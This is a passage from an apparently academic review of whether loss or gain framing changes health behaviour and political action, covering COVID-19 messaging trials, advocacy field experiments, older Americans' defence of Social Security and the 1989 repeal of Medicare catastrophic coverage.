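A later meta-analysis, *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes, intentions, and behaviors in physically inactive adults*, found no significant advantage for either frame. In 8 studies with 1,110 participants, people who read gain messages exercised more by 0.15 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.34). This is close to Gallagher and Updegraff's correlation of .083, which is equivalent to about 0.17 standard deviations, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect. The results for intentions were similarly uncertain.

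### The 84-country experiment

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test framing on a much larger scale. Between April and September 2020, Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits*, collected answers from 15,929 people in 84 countries and 48 languages. Every participant read four recommendations adapted from the World Health Organization: stay home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate after exposure. Above them stood either a gain or a loss message, chosen at random. One pair read:

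- **Gain:** "If you practice these four steps, you can protect yourself and others."
- **Loss:** "If you do not practice these four steps, you can endanger yourself and others."

Dorison and colleagues wrote two other pairs, one aimed more at the reader and one about health, to make sure the results did not depend on particular words.

| Outcome | Effect of the loss message, compared with the gain message |
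|---|---|
| Intention to follow the advice (7-point scale) | 0.03 higher, not significant |
| Support for government measures (7-point scale) | 0.04 higher, not significant |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (7-point scale) | 0.01 higher, not significant |
| Asking for more information | 1.2 percentage points lower, not significant |
| Anxiety (5-point scale) | 0.28 higher, significant |

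The effect on anxiety was 0.25 standard deviations, which would leave about 60 percent of people in the loss group more anxious than the average person in the gain group. It was larger than the difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to the virus and those who did not. The effect was similar for all three wordings and consistent across countries. The researchers repeated the anxiety analysis in 162 defensible ways and found a significant increase every time.

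The evidence on intentions is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the average intention to comply was already 6.47 out of 7, leaving little room for any message to raise it. The questions about policy and information did not have this problem, and they also showed no significant effect. In most of the alternative analyses, the loss message made people slightly less likely to ask for information, the opposite of what research on anxious citizens would predict. Still, each participant saw the messages in a single session, and most people had probably already made up their minds about masks and staying home. A frame might matter more for an unfamiliar issue, or after months of repetition.

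### Politics and health compared

On average, framing changes health behavior by at most about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the largest average effects favor gain frames. If loss frames made readers feel a forgone benefit as a real loss, and losses weighed about twice as much as gains, loss frames should have a clear advantage. The simplest explanation for why they don't is that the reader's reference point doesn't change. Someone who reads that she will "lose" the benefits of exercise may see that she never had them.

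Negative arguments do better in politics, at least at first, but political experiments often compare arguments that make different claims, whereas health researchers usually write the same advice in two ways. For example, a warning that a trade agreement will destroy jobs gives the reader a reason that a promise of cheaper goods does not. When researchers held the facts constant in political experiments, a loss frame did not raise support for a policy. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between politics and health comes from the content of the arguments and from many policies threatening something people already have.

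Arceneaux's experiments are the main evidence against that conclusion, because his loss arguments were more persuasive on both sides of an issue. He also thought they worked best when people were anxious, yet loss messages had almost no advantage in 2020, when much of the world was anxious. Both could be true if anxiety helps people choose between competing arguments but adds little to advice they already accept. Testing this would require repeating his design with a sample closer in size to the COVID-19 experiment's and a policy on which few people have firm views.

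## Threat and opportunity appeals: membership, donations and contacting officials

Advocacy groups need their appeals to produce action as well as agreement. Many organizers believe that warnings bring in more members, money and phone calls than promises do. Researchers can test this belief more directly than most claims about loss aversion, because a group can make the same request of everyone and vary only the reason it gives.

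### Why groups grow when their interests are threatened

The political scientist David Truman argued that people organize when something disturbs their circumstances. As Walker (1983) summarizes the theory, each disturbance sets off waves of new groups until the political system is stable again. The economist Mancur Olson objected that noticing a shared threat is not enough to overcome the collective action problem.

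Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, studied changes over time in the membership of the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders to explain why people join interest groups. His model predicted that people respond to the political benefits of membership in threatening times, and the membership figures supported this.

According to Wikisum's *Hansen*, another set of student notes of uncertain accuracy, Hansen drew on prospect theory. Suppose a farmer receives a subsidy of $1,000 a year and hears that Congress may end it. Paying $50 in dues is a risk, since the group may fail if too few others join, but people take risks to avoid losses. A farmer who hopes for a new $1,000 subsidy faces a gain instead, so he is more likely to keep his $50. This does not fully answer Olson, because one farmer's dues barely change the group's chance of success in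 either case.

Membership totals also cannot show why people joined. A threat to farm subsidies makes news and gives the Farm Bureau a reason to recruit harder, and either could bring in members. The same problem applies to the best-known recent example, the rush of new members and donations to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The rush shows that people act when they feel threatened, but not how many would have acted for an equally large opportunity.

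### Raising money and signatures for abortion rights

Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, compared threat and opportunity appeals with the help of NARAL Ohio, an abortion rights group. Their earlier surveys with colleagues had found that people who saw a threat to a policy they favored were more likely to give money to interest groups, while seeing an opportunity had no reliable effect. But those surveys relied on what people said they had given or would give.

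In the late 1990s they mailed 9,000 letters to women who were registered Democrats in the parts of Franklin County, Ohio, where NARAL had the most members. None of the women belonged to the group. Each letter asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard urging President Bill Clinton to support abortion rights, which the woman could sign and return to NARAL.

Miller and Krosnick randomly assigned each woman to one of three letters. In the threat letter, they described bills in Congress to restrict abortion and wrote that women would "lose many of the rights they currently have" if the bills passed. In the opportunity letter, they described bills to remove restrictions and wrote that women would "gain many of the rights they currently do not have". They left the bills out of the control letter. Congress was considering all of these bills, so the experiment compared a real threat with a real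 opportunity instead of two descriptions of one policy.

About 1,300 letters came back undelivered. The table shows what happened to the rest.

| Letter | Delivered | Gave money | Returned the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not, but too few people donated to support this. The threat letter brought in one more donor than the opportunity letter. Its advantage over the control letter was significant only at the 10 percent level, on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If the 17 donors in the threat and control groups had been equally likely to come from either group, 11 or more would have come from the threat group about one time in six.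 To detect a difference of this size reliably, NARAL would have needed to deliver about 13,000 letters to each group, five times as many as it did.

The opportunity letter did best on postcards, leading the threat letter 39 to 23. This is the widest gap in the experiment, and chance alone would produce one at least as wide about 6 percent of the time. It is the only difference between the two letters that comes close to the usual standard of significance, and it goes against the claim that losses mobilize more than gains.

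Miller and Krosnick suggested that people choose the action that suits the situation. Someone who fears hostile bills may fund an organization that can fight them, while someone who hears that Congress is already moving the right way may prefer to encourage a friendly president to join in. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A friendly president is also useful against hostile bills because he can veto them. Miller and Krosnick replied that Congress can override a veto, but that takes two-thirds of both houses.

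The experiment may have understated the effect of threat. Even the control letter described a loss, opening with a claim that safe abortions were harder to get than at any time since 1973, when the Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade*. The women had probably received many of NARAL's earlier appeals and ignored them. Miller and Krosnick called the likely result "threat fatigue" and suggested that threats may recruit new members without keeping them active.

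### Calls to voters and to a governor

Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019), in *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, ran four field experiments by telephone. On the weekend before the 2010 election, callers encouraged registered voters in Illinois, Michigan, New York and Pennsylvania to vote. The positive script was about improving the economy and enjoying clean air and water, while the negative script was about avoiding job losses and protecting clean air and water. Official records later showed who had voted.

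The negative script led by 0.8 percentage points, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = .25). In LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (2019), a summary for general readers, Mann and colleagues wrote that both messages had raised turnout, but their article reports a statistically significant increase only for the negative script. Among everyone assigned to a call, whether or not the callers reached them, turnout was 0.6 points higher with the negative script and 0.3 points higher with the positive one than in a group that received no call.

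A frame's effect could have faded between the call and the election, so Mann and colleagues next studied an act that people could complete at once. An environmental advocacy organization was trying to stop a state governor from weakening two rules, on carbon pollution and on oil and gas companies' waste pits. Its callers explained the issue and offered to connect people directly to the governor's office, a method campaigners call a patch-through call. The organization had chosen 60,619 households that seemed likely to support it, and the callers reached about 7 percent.

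For the carbon rule, the positive script promised clean energy jobs and better air if the rule stayed, while the negative script warned of lost jobs, wildfires and drought if it was removed. The table gives the share of people reached who voted or who agreed to be connected.

| Experiment | Positive script | Negative script | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, November 2010 | 37.2% of 8,698 | 38.0% of 8,419 | 0.8 (0.7) |
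| Carbon rule, December 2011 | 20.8% of 518 | 19.3% of 522 | −1.5 (2.5) |
| Waste pits, January 2012 | 20.2% of 494 | 26.0% of 480 | 5.8 (2.7) |
| Waste pits, April 2012 | 22.9% of 1,025 | 23.3% of 1,032 | 0.3 (1.9) |

The negative script's January advantage vanished in April, when callers used exactly the same scripts on similar households and about twice as many people. Mann and colleagues found nothing in the news or the political situation to explain the change, and they suspected that the January result was luck. Across all four experiments, the negative script's average advantage was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8, which is consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.7 points to an advantage of about 2.5. The experiments are evidence against a large advantage, but they don't rule out one of 2 points, which would still be useful to a campaign.

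The calls about the governor also provide only limited evidence on how threat and opportunity compare. In both carbon scripts, callers said that the governor wanted to overturn an existing rule, so everyone heard about a threat and only the description of what was at stake varied. Mann and colleagues considered this an easy test for the negative frame because it combined bad news, a loss and a defense of the status quo, but the positive script defended the status quo too. The results fit the health experiments, in which rewording the same advice made little difference, but they don't show whether a real threat moves people more than a real opportunity.

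More than a fifth of the people the callers reached agreed to contact the governor, compared with about 1 percent who returned NARAL's postcard. The comparison overstates the calls' advantage, because it leaves out households that nobody reached and because the organization had picked likely supporters to call. Still, connecting someone on the spot removes much of the effort of acting (C in the calculus of voting), whatever script the caller uses.

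Groups that test only a warning can easily credit loss aversion for an effect that any message might have had. The Environmental Voter Project, an advocacy group, found in its *May 2022 Experiment Testing the Impact of Loss Aversion Mail* that its mailing raised turnout in Pennsylvania's primary by 0.8 percentage points over a control group. That figure measures the effect of the mailing as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a letter about gains would have done worse.

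### When a warning makes people hold back

Loss messages can even reduce action. In *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, Levine and Kline (2019) found that messages about losses from climate change could persuade people more than messages about gains but mobilize them less.

In May 2016, Levine and Kline worked with an advocacy organization to email women over 25 on a mailing list of people who cared about environmental and other liberal causes. Each email asked the reader to sign a petition for clean energy. The loss version described how action would reduce the risk of floods, droughts, and food and water shortages. The gain version described cleaner air and water and a healthier society, and a control version mentioned neither. The loss version did not bring in more signatures. The researchers could not tell who had opened the email, so their results average over many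 people who never read it.

That November they gave similar texts to 526 people on Mechanical Turk and asked whether they would join the mailing list of 350.org, a climate group that would then invite them to contact officials. The loss message made people less likely to join if they had faced a health emergency in their household during the past year.

Levine and Kline's explanation is that a warning can remind people of what they already lack. Someone who reads that climate change will damage her health worries more about the issue. If she or a relative has just been seriously ill, the warning also reminds her of what poor health already keeps her from doing. Her time and energy then seem scarcer, and she is less willing to give them to a campaign. In a working paper, *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, they describe such people as more concerned about the issue yet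 less willing to give scarce resources to it. In terms of the calculus of voting, the message raises both the benefit at stake (B) and the cost of acting (C).

They tested part of this explanation in another survey in May 2018. Among people with a recent health emergency, the loss message increased agreement that what they had read made them think of things they could not do because of their own or their family's health (0.11 higher than with the control message, p = .04). It had no such effect among everyone else (−0.01, p = .80). The message did not make either group more likely to say they would avoid climate organizations because the outcome was too uncertain, which counts against one rival explanation.

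This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The gain message moved people with health emergencies in the same direction by 0.07, which was not significant but is not far from 0.11. The 2018 survey did not measure activism, and the 2016 survey had only about 60 to 80 people with a health emergency in each group. Illness is also not random, so people who had faced an emergency may have differed in other ways that affected how they responded. The loss and gain messages also named different consequences, so they were not exact opposites.

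The explanation fits the finding that lasting disadvantage makes people less likely to protest. If the explanation is right, a letter warning of a pension cut may be least effective at mobilizing retirees who are already short of money, even though they have the most to lose.

### Harm done and harm allowed

Bergstrand's experiment on grievances compared losses with gains, and also harms caused by action with harms caused by inaction. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than inaction that does the same damage, which psychologists call omission bias. For example, closing a clinic may seem worse than leaving it empty by never replacing a doctor who left.

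The results in *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* fit this tendency. Participants judged harms from action more immoral, unjust and important than harms from inaction. They also blamed the perpetrators more, felt stronger emotions and were more willing to join a campaign. This matters for comparisons of losses with gains because political losses usually come from action and missed gains from inaction. A legislature normally has to vote to take a benefit away, whereas people miss out on a new benefit when it does nothing. A campaign against a cut may therefore attract more support because there is someone to blame, even if people weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1).

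Omission bias might also explain why groups gain members after their opponents win an election. The winners have promised to act, and people can identify who is responsible for each plan. When a reform stalls, its supporters often have only inaction to blame, such as a committee's failure to meet.

Participants also perceived greater public support for grievances that involved a loss. That could encourage them to take part by making success seem more likely, or tempt them to leave the work to others, which is known as social loafing. Miller and Krosnick worried that social loafing would weaken opportunity appeals, since people who hear that powerful allies are already at work may decide they are not needed. Bergstrand's experiment cannot show which response would be more common if taking part meant giving up an evening.

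### Combining a threat with an opportunity

Warnings may work better when people also see something to hope for. In 2016 the political scientist Vanessa Cruz Nichols tested this with 1,001 Latino adults (Center for Political Studies, 2016). Some read online alerts about a threat (a proposal to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants), an opportunity (a proposal to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship), or both, while a control group read about messaging apps. Participants could then send an electronic postcard to their senators.

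In the unpublished draft *Rising to the Challenge*, Cruz Nichols reported that the alert combining threat and opportunity raised the chance of sending a postcard by about 10 percentage points compared with the control article or with either alert alone. Neither the threat nor the opportunity had a significant effect by itself. People who read the combined alert were also somewhat more willing to march and to talk about politics, but not to volunteer or vote. The opportunity alert alone lowered the stated intention to vote by about 5 points.

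The combined alert was longer and covered two proposals, so readers may simply have had more to respond to. But Cruz Nichols reported that the effect held in a later check in which every alert covered two issues and was the same length. In a second experiment, in the fall of 2017, she asked 1,351 Latino adults to write about the immigration debate in ways meant to make them fearful, hopeful or both. Writing meant to evoke both emotions had no significant effect overall on any form of participation, while writing meant to evoke only fear made people more likely to send a postcard.

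By then the Trump administration had moved to end a program that protected people brought to the United States illegally as children. With a real threat in the news, readers may not have needed another reason to act. But the two studies are hard to compare, because the second experiment induced emotions instead of describing policies. Cruz Nichols also dropped more than a quarter of its participants, mainly because they had written too little. Writing about both fear and hope made only Democrats more willing to volunteer and talk about politics, and it did not make them more likely to send a postcard. Small groups often produce such patterns by chance. *How to Sound the Alarms* (2020) nevertheless recommends the combined approach for Latino mobilization, which is a reasonable strategy to try.

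### Why membership surges and experiments disagree

Threatening events can bring many people to the ACLU, even though threatening messages have little effect in experiments. Part of the reason is that after a hostile election, people hear about the danger every day from news reports and friends and can see who is responsible, so an extra sentence in a letter adds little. In most of these experiments, people in every group were also living through the same events, so comparing the randomized groups measured only the effect of the wording.

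Small effects can also produce large surges in donors when a threat reaches many people. The threat letter in Ohio brought in about 0.2 percentage points more donors than the control letter. That estimate is uncertain, but if it were right and a threat had the same effect on 50 million sympathizers, a group would gain about 100,000 donors. That increase would transform most organizations, even though 99.8 percent of sympathizers would have behaved no differently.

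Organizers respond to threats as well, and may send more appeals. Suppose a group sends a million letters in a quiet year and gets the control letter's response rate of 0.23 percent, or about 2,300 donations. If it sends five million letters after a hostile election, it will get about five times as many donations even if the recipients are no more willing to give. To know whether people had become more willing, its staff would have to divide the number of donations by the number of letters.

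Studies also differ in what they measure. The clearest evidence for loss frames comes from what people think or say they would do, while the field experiments count votes, donations, signatures and calls. Mann and colleagues note that intentions are only weakly correlated with behavior. Surges in membership do reflect actual behavior, but election outcomes aren't randomly assigned, so it is harder to tell whether threat caused the surges.

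*Threat, Mobilization, and Latino Voting in the 2018 Election* (Reny, Wilcox-Archuleta and Cruz Nichols, 2019) found that Latinos cast substantially more ballots in the 2018 midterms than in 2014. In a ten-week tracking poll of 2,767 Latinos, a sense of threat seemed to get people to vote only when combined with mobilization. The poll was not an experiment, and campaigns often contact people who already seem likely to vote, so some of the difference may come from whom they chose to contact.

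## Older Americans, Social Security and the repeal of Medicare catastrophic coverage

Older Americans are the usual example of people who fight to keep what they have. They have defended Social Security against cuts for decades, but in 1989 they persuaded Congress to repeal the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which had given them new health benefits the year before. Loss aversion could explain both campaigns, since a pension cut and the Act's new tax both take money away, although it fits the repeal less well given who protested and who stayed silent.

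### How Social Security made older people politically active

In the 1950s, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people, and only some older Americans received Social Security pensions, which were modest. By the 1970s, Social Security reached nearly everyone over retirement age, kept most of them out of poverty and paid benefits that rose with prices. Medicare added health insurance in 1965. By the early 1980s, older people were more likely than younger ones to vote, give money to campaigns and contact officials.

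In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that Social Security caused much of this change. It gave older people a steady income, better health and the freedom to stop working. It tied their living standards to government decisions, so they had a reason to follow politics. It also turned people who had little in common except their age into a group with a shared interest, which political parties and organizations such as AARP, the largest association of older Americans, could appeal to.

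Free time partly made up for older people's lower education and family income. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) used a 1990 survey in which people aged 65 and over reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five hours for people aged 35 to 49. A third of the older group had not finished high school, compared with 9 percent of the younger group. The older group's average family income was about half the younger group's, but its households were smaller, so its income per person was 88 percent as high.

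The first chapter of Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes a loop. A generous program gives people the means to take part in politics. They defend the program when politicians threaten it, and because it survives, it keeps giving them those means. Campbell contrasts them with welfare recipients, who also depended on the government but took part even less than their incomes and education would predict. Welfare lost its status as an entitlement in the 1990s. Campbell points to the design of the program, in which caseworkers asked probing personal questions and seemed to have great discretion over benefits. People who had been through this felt they had little influence on the government.

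Losing welfare can hurt a poor family at least as much as a pension cut hurts a retiree, so the severity of the loss cannot explain why retirees were so much better at resisting cuts. The comparison supports Campbell's emphasis on resources, efficacy and organization. It does not prove that Social Security caused the whole rise in older people's activity, because people who retired in the 1980s also differed from those who retired in the 1950s in ways unrelated to their pensions.

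### Who complains about Social Security

Richer Americans usually take more part in politics than poorer ones. If people act because they have a lot at stake, Social Security should be an exception, since poorer retirees depend on it far more. The middle column below gives Campbell's figures for 1992, and the last column is derived from them.

| People aged 65 and over, by income | Share of income from Social Security | Income lost if benefits fell by 10 percent |
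|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 82% | 8.2% |
| Second fifth | 81% | 8.1% |
| Middle fifth | 64% | 6.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 45% | 4.5% |
| Richest fifth | 18% | 1.8% |

The 1990 survey asked people in households that received Social Security whether, in the previous five years, they had contacted an official to complain about their payments, considered a candidate's position on the payments when deciding how to vote, or given money to a campaign partly out of concern about them. Campbell analyzed the answers of 235 people aged 65 and over and estimated that the chance of complaining fell steadily as income rose, while the chance of voting or giving with Social Security in mind rose with income at first and then fell among the well-off. Campbell had expected this second pattern, since people vote for many reasons at once and the poorest have no money to give.

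The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even among the poorest, the estimated chance of having complained was at most about 6 percent, so the result probably depends on fewer than 20 people. Income did not have a significant effect on complaints by itself (a coefficient of −0.014 with a standard error of 0.024). Campbell reports that income and its square were jointly significant at the 0.1 percent level in all three analyses, but for donations this does not fit her other figures. The whole model explained too little of the variation among 234 people (a Cox and Snell R² of 0.02) for any part of it to pass such a strict test.

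The question about complaints is also a loose measure of resistance to cuts. Someone who wrote about a late or incorrect check would answer yes, and Campbell lists such requests for help among the reasons people write.

Even if the pattern is real, it reflects how much people have at stake, not whether they stand to gain or lose. A 10 percent cut in benefits would lower the income of the poorest fifth by 8.2 percent, and a 10 percent increase would raise it by the same amount. Campbell's explanation therefore predicts that poorer retirees would also be the strongest supporters of higher benefits, even if they weighed losses and gains equally (λ = 1).

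Organizers may also account for part of the pattern. In a 1996 survey, political parties had contacted poorer older people as often as richer ones, and middle-income older people more often than either. Among adults under 65, the chance of contact rose with income. Many poorer retirees also went to senior centers and meal programs, where they heard people discuss politics. In a 1960s study that Campbell cites, 68 percent of the members of old people's clubs thought that older people should organize to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of similar nonmembers. People who already held that view may have been more likely to join.

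### Threats to Social Security since 1981

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut benefits for people who retired early and to delay the yearly increase that kept pensions in line with prices. Older people sent a surge of letters to Congress, and the proposals were soon dropped. Congress did reduce future pensions in 1983, but most of the reduction was years away. In a 1981 survey, 81 percent of older people said they closely followed news about legislation to change Social Security, compared with 54 percent of younger adults. No age group followed any other topic on the list as closely, including income tax cuts and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana.

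Campbell later studied survey data on letter writing through the 1980s. Older people wrote more when Social Security or Medicare was under threat, and the increase was larger among those the proposed changes would have hurt more. This is better evidence that threats mobilize people than a comparison of rich and poor at one moment, because people's education and habits do not change in a few months and so cannot explain a sudden surge. But news coverage and the number of appeals from seniors' groups can change that quickly, so the surges reflect the combined effect of the threat and the publicity around it.

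The same is true of 2005, when President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their payroll taxes into private investment accounts. Older people fought the plan, and Congress never voted on it. Bush had promised that nothing would change for anyone aged 55 or over, so retirees who opposed him either did not believe the promise or were defending the program for other people. *Policy Makes Politics* (Campbell, 2012) describes another obstacle, the "double payment" problem identified by the political scientist Paul Pierson. Today's payroll taxes pay today's pensions, so workers saving for themselves would also have had to keep paying for people already retired. That would have made the plan hard to pass even without opposition from retirees.

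In 2025 the dispute turned to the quality of the service. The Social Security Administration announced plans to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000 and to make many applicants prove their identity online or at an office instead of by telephone. It dropped most of the identity plan within weeks, after objections from groups representing older and disabled people. Monthly payments did not change, but someone who cannot use a computer or travel to an office could have lost access to a pension. Social Security was a prominent theme of the national protests that April, but people were also marching against many other Trump administration policies, so the size of the crowds is weak evidence of how they felt about the Social Security changes.

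Older people did not have the chance in any of these episodes to win a benefit as large as the one they were defending. Some evidence suggests that they also act when they stand to gain. In the 1950s Congress repeatedly extended Social Security to new occupations and raised its benefits, and Yellin, in *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, describes massive letter-writing campaigns by ordinary Americans in those years. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* reports a similar result for voting. Old Age Assistance, a New Deal program for poor older people, mobilized its recipients, including Republicans, and as a result President Franklin Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties. This result fits the idea that a benefit gives people the means to take part in politics, whether or not anyone threatens it.

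### What the catastrophic coverage law offered and what it cost

In 1986 Reagan asked his health secretary, Otis Bowen, for ways to protect Americans from ruinous medical bills. Bowen suggested limiting what Medicare patients had to pay. Congress added other benefits, and on July 1, 1988, Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, the largest expansion of Medicare since the program began. *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988* (Morreale, 1991) compares coverage before and after the act.

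| | Medicare in 1988 | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 90 days per illness and 60 reserve days in a lifetime, with daily charges for long stays | Unlimited days after a single deductible |
| Skilled nursing facility | 100 days, only after three days in a hospital | 150 days, with no hospital stay required |
| Doctors' bills | Patient pays 20 percent, with no limit | Yearly limit of $1,370 on the patient's share |
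| Prescription drugs | Almost none outside the hospital | Half the cost above $600 from 1991, rising to 80 percent by 1993 |
| Breast cancer screening | None | Included |
| Relief for unpaid family carers | None | Up to 80 hours a year |

The Act did not cover long stays in nursing homes, which were the expense that many older people feared most.

Reagan had insisted that the expansion should not add to the federal deficit, so Medicare beneficiaries had to pay for all of it. Everyone enrolled in the part of Medicare that covers doctors would pay an extra $4 a month, rising to $10.20 by 1993. About 40 percent of beneficiaries would also pay a surtax of $22.50 for every $150 they owed in federal income tax, up to $800 a person. A single retiree who owed $1,500 in income tax would pay an extra $273 a year, made up of a $225 surtax and $48 in premiums. About 5 percent of beneficiaries would pay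 the full $800, and by 1993 the maximum would reach $1,050.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated how the Medicare catastrophic coverage law would affect people at different income levels once all the benefits were available. Flynn's (1997) master's thesis, *Fiscal Policy Implications of the 1988 Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, reproduces the estimates from work by the economist Marilyn Moon.

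| Income group | Change in medical bills | Change in premiums and surtax | Net change in yearly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10 percent | −$237 | +$80 | −$158 |
| 11 to 30 percent | −$221 | +$81 | −$140 |
| 31 to 50 percent | −$195 | +$89 | −$106 |
| 51 to 70 percent | −$189 | +$157 | −$32 |
| 71 to 90 percent | −$171 | +$373 | +$203 |
| Richest 10 percent | −$161 | +$597 | +$436 |

On average, the poorest 70 percent stood to gain and the richest 30 percent stood to lose. Flynn nevertheless concludes that the Act was a good deal even for well-off people who already had private insurance. He adds the increase in what Medicare would pay per person ($194) to the fall in what patients would pay themselves ($172), which counts much of the same money twice because Medicare would be paying bills that patients had paid before.

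Averages also don't show how few people would use the benefits in a given year. The Congressional Budget Office expected 3.8 percent of beneficiaries to use the new hospital coverage, 7 percent to reach the limit on doctors' bills and 16.8 percent to qualify for help with drugs. Most people would therefore pay the charge every year but benefit only occasionally, if ever. Such insurance can still be worth buying, but people notice a certain payment more easily than protection they don't end up using.

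The estimates also allow a rough calculation of how loss aversion could have affected support for the Act. If people counted lower medical bills as a gain and the new charges as a loss, and weighed the two separately, as voters do in Alesina and Passarelli's model, then with a λ of 1 the poorest 70 percent would favor the Act because they would gain from it overall. People between the 51st and 70th percentiles would pay $157 to save $189, so they would oppose it if λ exceeded 1.2. With a λ of 2, which is about the usual size, only the poorer half would still support it.

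An early poll does not show this. In December 1988, AARP, which had lobbied for the Act, surveyed 657 people aged 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Elderly in Poll Back Catastrophic Care, Complain of Cost* that 65 percent supported the new program, although 63 percent thought it cost too much for what it offered. That support is closer to the 70 percent who stood to gain than to an even split. But only half of those surveyed said they were familiar with the program, so many cannot have compared its costs with its benefits.

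### The campaign for repeal

Older people began paying for the Act before they could use most of it. The government deducted the extra $4 from Social Security checks starting in January 1989, when only the hospital and nursing benefits had begun. The surtax on 1989 incomes was not due until April 1990, so during the 1989 protests it was still mostly a threat, and people could hope to stop it.

The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare was the chief opponent of the Act and had objected to it before it passed. Its mass mailings urged people to act "to save their Medicare benefits" and warned of an extra $800 a year, although only about one beneficiary in 20 would have paid that much. The mailings presented a law that mainly added benefits as a loss. In January 1989 the National Association of Retired Federal Employees and the Retired Officers Association joined the campaign,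 and the National Committee announced another mailing to 3 million members.

In the spring of 1989 the Treasury predicted that the surtax would raise billions of dollars more than the program needed, and people who already resented it complained that they were paying to reduce the deficit. Soon afterward the Congressional Budget Office concluded that drugs would cost twice as much as it had first estimated and nursing facilities six times as much. Some senators had suggested that the charges could fall, but now they might have to rise.

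By June, Senator John McCain of Arizona had received 20,000 letters about the Act and said no more than 10 supported it. In August an angry crowd confronted Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House tax committee, in his home district in Illinois, and an elderly woman beat the hood of his car with a cane in front of television cameras. Congress considered halving the surtax. It also considered letting people opt out of the new benefits, but only if they gave up Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills as well. Representative Brian Donnelly, a former supporter of the Act, called that choice "about as voluntary as a prison sentence".

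On October 4, 1989, the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal. Two days later the Senate voted 99 to 0 to abolish the surtax and most of the new benefits but keep the unlimited hospital coverage. The two chambers could not agree on the Senate's compromise, and Congress completed the repeal early on November 22. It kept some provisions for poor people, mainly help with Medicare charges and wider Medicaid coverage for pregnant women and infants. Members were so eager to end the protests that they accepted repeal even though it would cost the federal government about $4 billion in 1990.

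### Why the Act's opponents won

Many of the protesters stood to lose money under the Act, and would have objected even if they weighed losses and gains equally (a λ of 1). In 1987, 72 percent of older Medicare patients had private "Medigap" policies, which pay bills that Medicare does not. Among those with family incomes of $25,000 or more, the figure was 87 percent in 1984. Some former employers paid for these policies, and a retiree with such a plan could owe up to $848 a year in new charges for coverage she already had. Waxman, a member of Congress who had reluctantly voted for repeal, wrote soon afterward in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* that the best-organized opponents had this kind of insurance and that unions had given up pay increases to get it.

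People who paid for their own Medigap coverage had less reason to object, because the Act allowed insurers to charge less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some*, federal auditors estimated that repeal would raise the average monthly premium of $58.71 by 15.4 percent, or about $9. This increase was more than twice the $4 monthly charge, so a Medigap customer who owed no surtax lost money from the repeal.

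Misinformation may explain why some older people opposed the Act. Critics claimed that older people would have to pay for the care of AIDS patients and of poor mothers and infants. But the help for mothers and infants came from general taxes, and forecasters expected AIDS patients to account for only 1 percent of Medicare spending in 1993. Flynn argues that the loudest opponents included people who wrongly believed they would pay the surtax, and he blames Congress for explaining the Act badly.

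The best evidence on opinions fits poorly with both this explanation and loss aversion. *Older Americans' Attitudes toward the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988* (Day 1993) used surveys to study why older people were so divided. Opponents of the Act were more likely to have high incomes, be under 75, be Republicans and distrust the government. People's expectations about how the Act would affect their own taxes and benefits made no significant difference. If a mistaken fear of the $800 charge had driven the opposition, those who expected to pay more should have opposed the Act more.

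Income did matter in Day's analysis, and because it largely determined who would actually pay, it may have captured some of the self-interest that the direct question missed. Day also studied opinions, not letters to Congress, and people who expected to pay a lot may have been much more likely to write than others who disliked the Act just as strongly. Still, her results suggest that many older people's views of the Act depended on party and trust as well as money.

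Many older people also thought the new charges broke an agreement. They had paid into Medicare while they worked and regarded it as an entitlement. Younger taxpayers had always paid most of its costs. Morreale argues that the Act departed from this tradition by asking older people to pay for their own new benefits, and by raising taxes on some of them just after the 1986 tax reform had lowered rates for everyone else. This sense of unfairness can make people angry at even a small charge, just as respondents in Kahneman and colleagues' surveys objected to some price increases however small.

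Anger about nursing homes is the part of the story that loss aversion has the most difficulty explaining. Older people had a 25 to 43 percent chance of ever entering a nursing home or similar institution, and a year there could cost $30,000 or more. Many had expected a law about catastrophic costs to cover this, and in 1988, 80 percent of beneficiaries wrongly believed that Medicare already did. *Seniors Seek Care They Need, Not Free Ride*, an August 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that older people would pay for benefits they wanted. Even the Heritage Foundation, in *Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, called long-term care the protection older people needed most.

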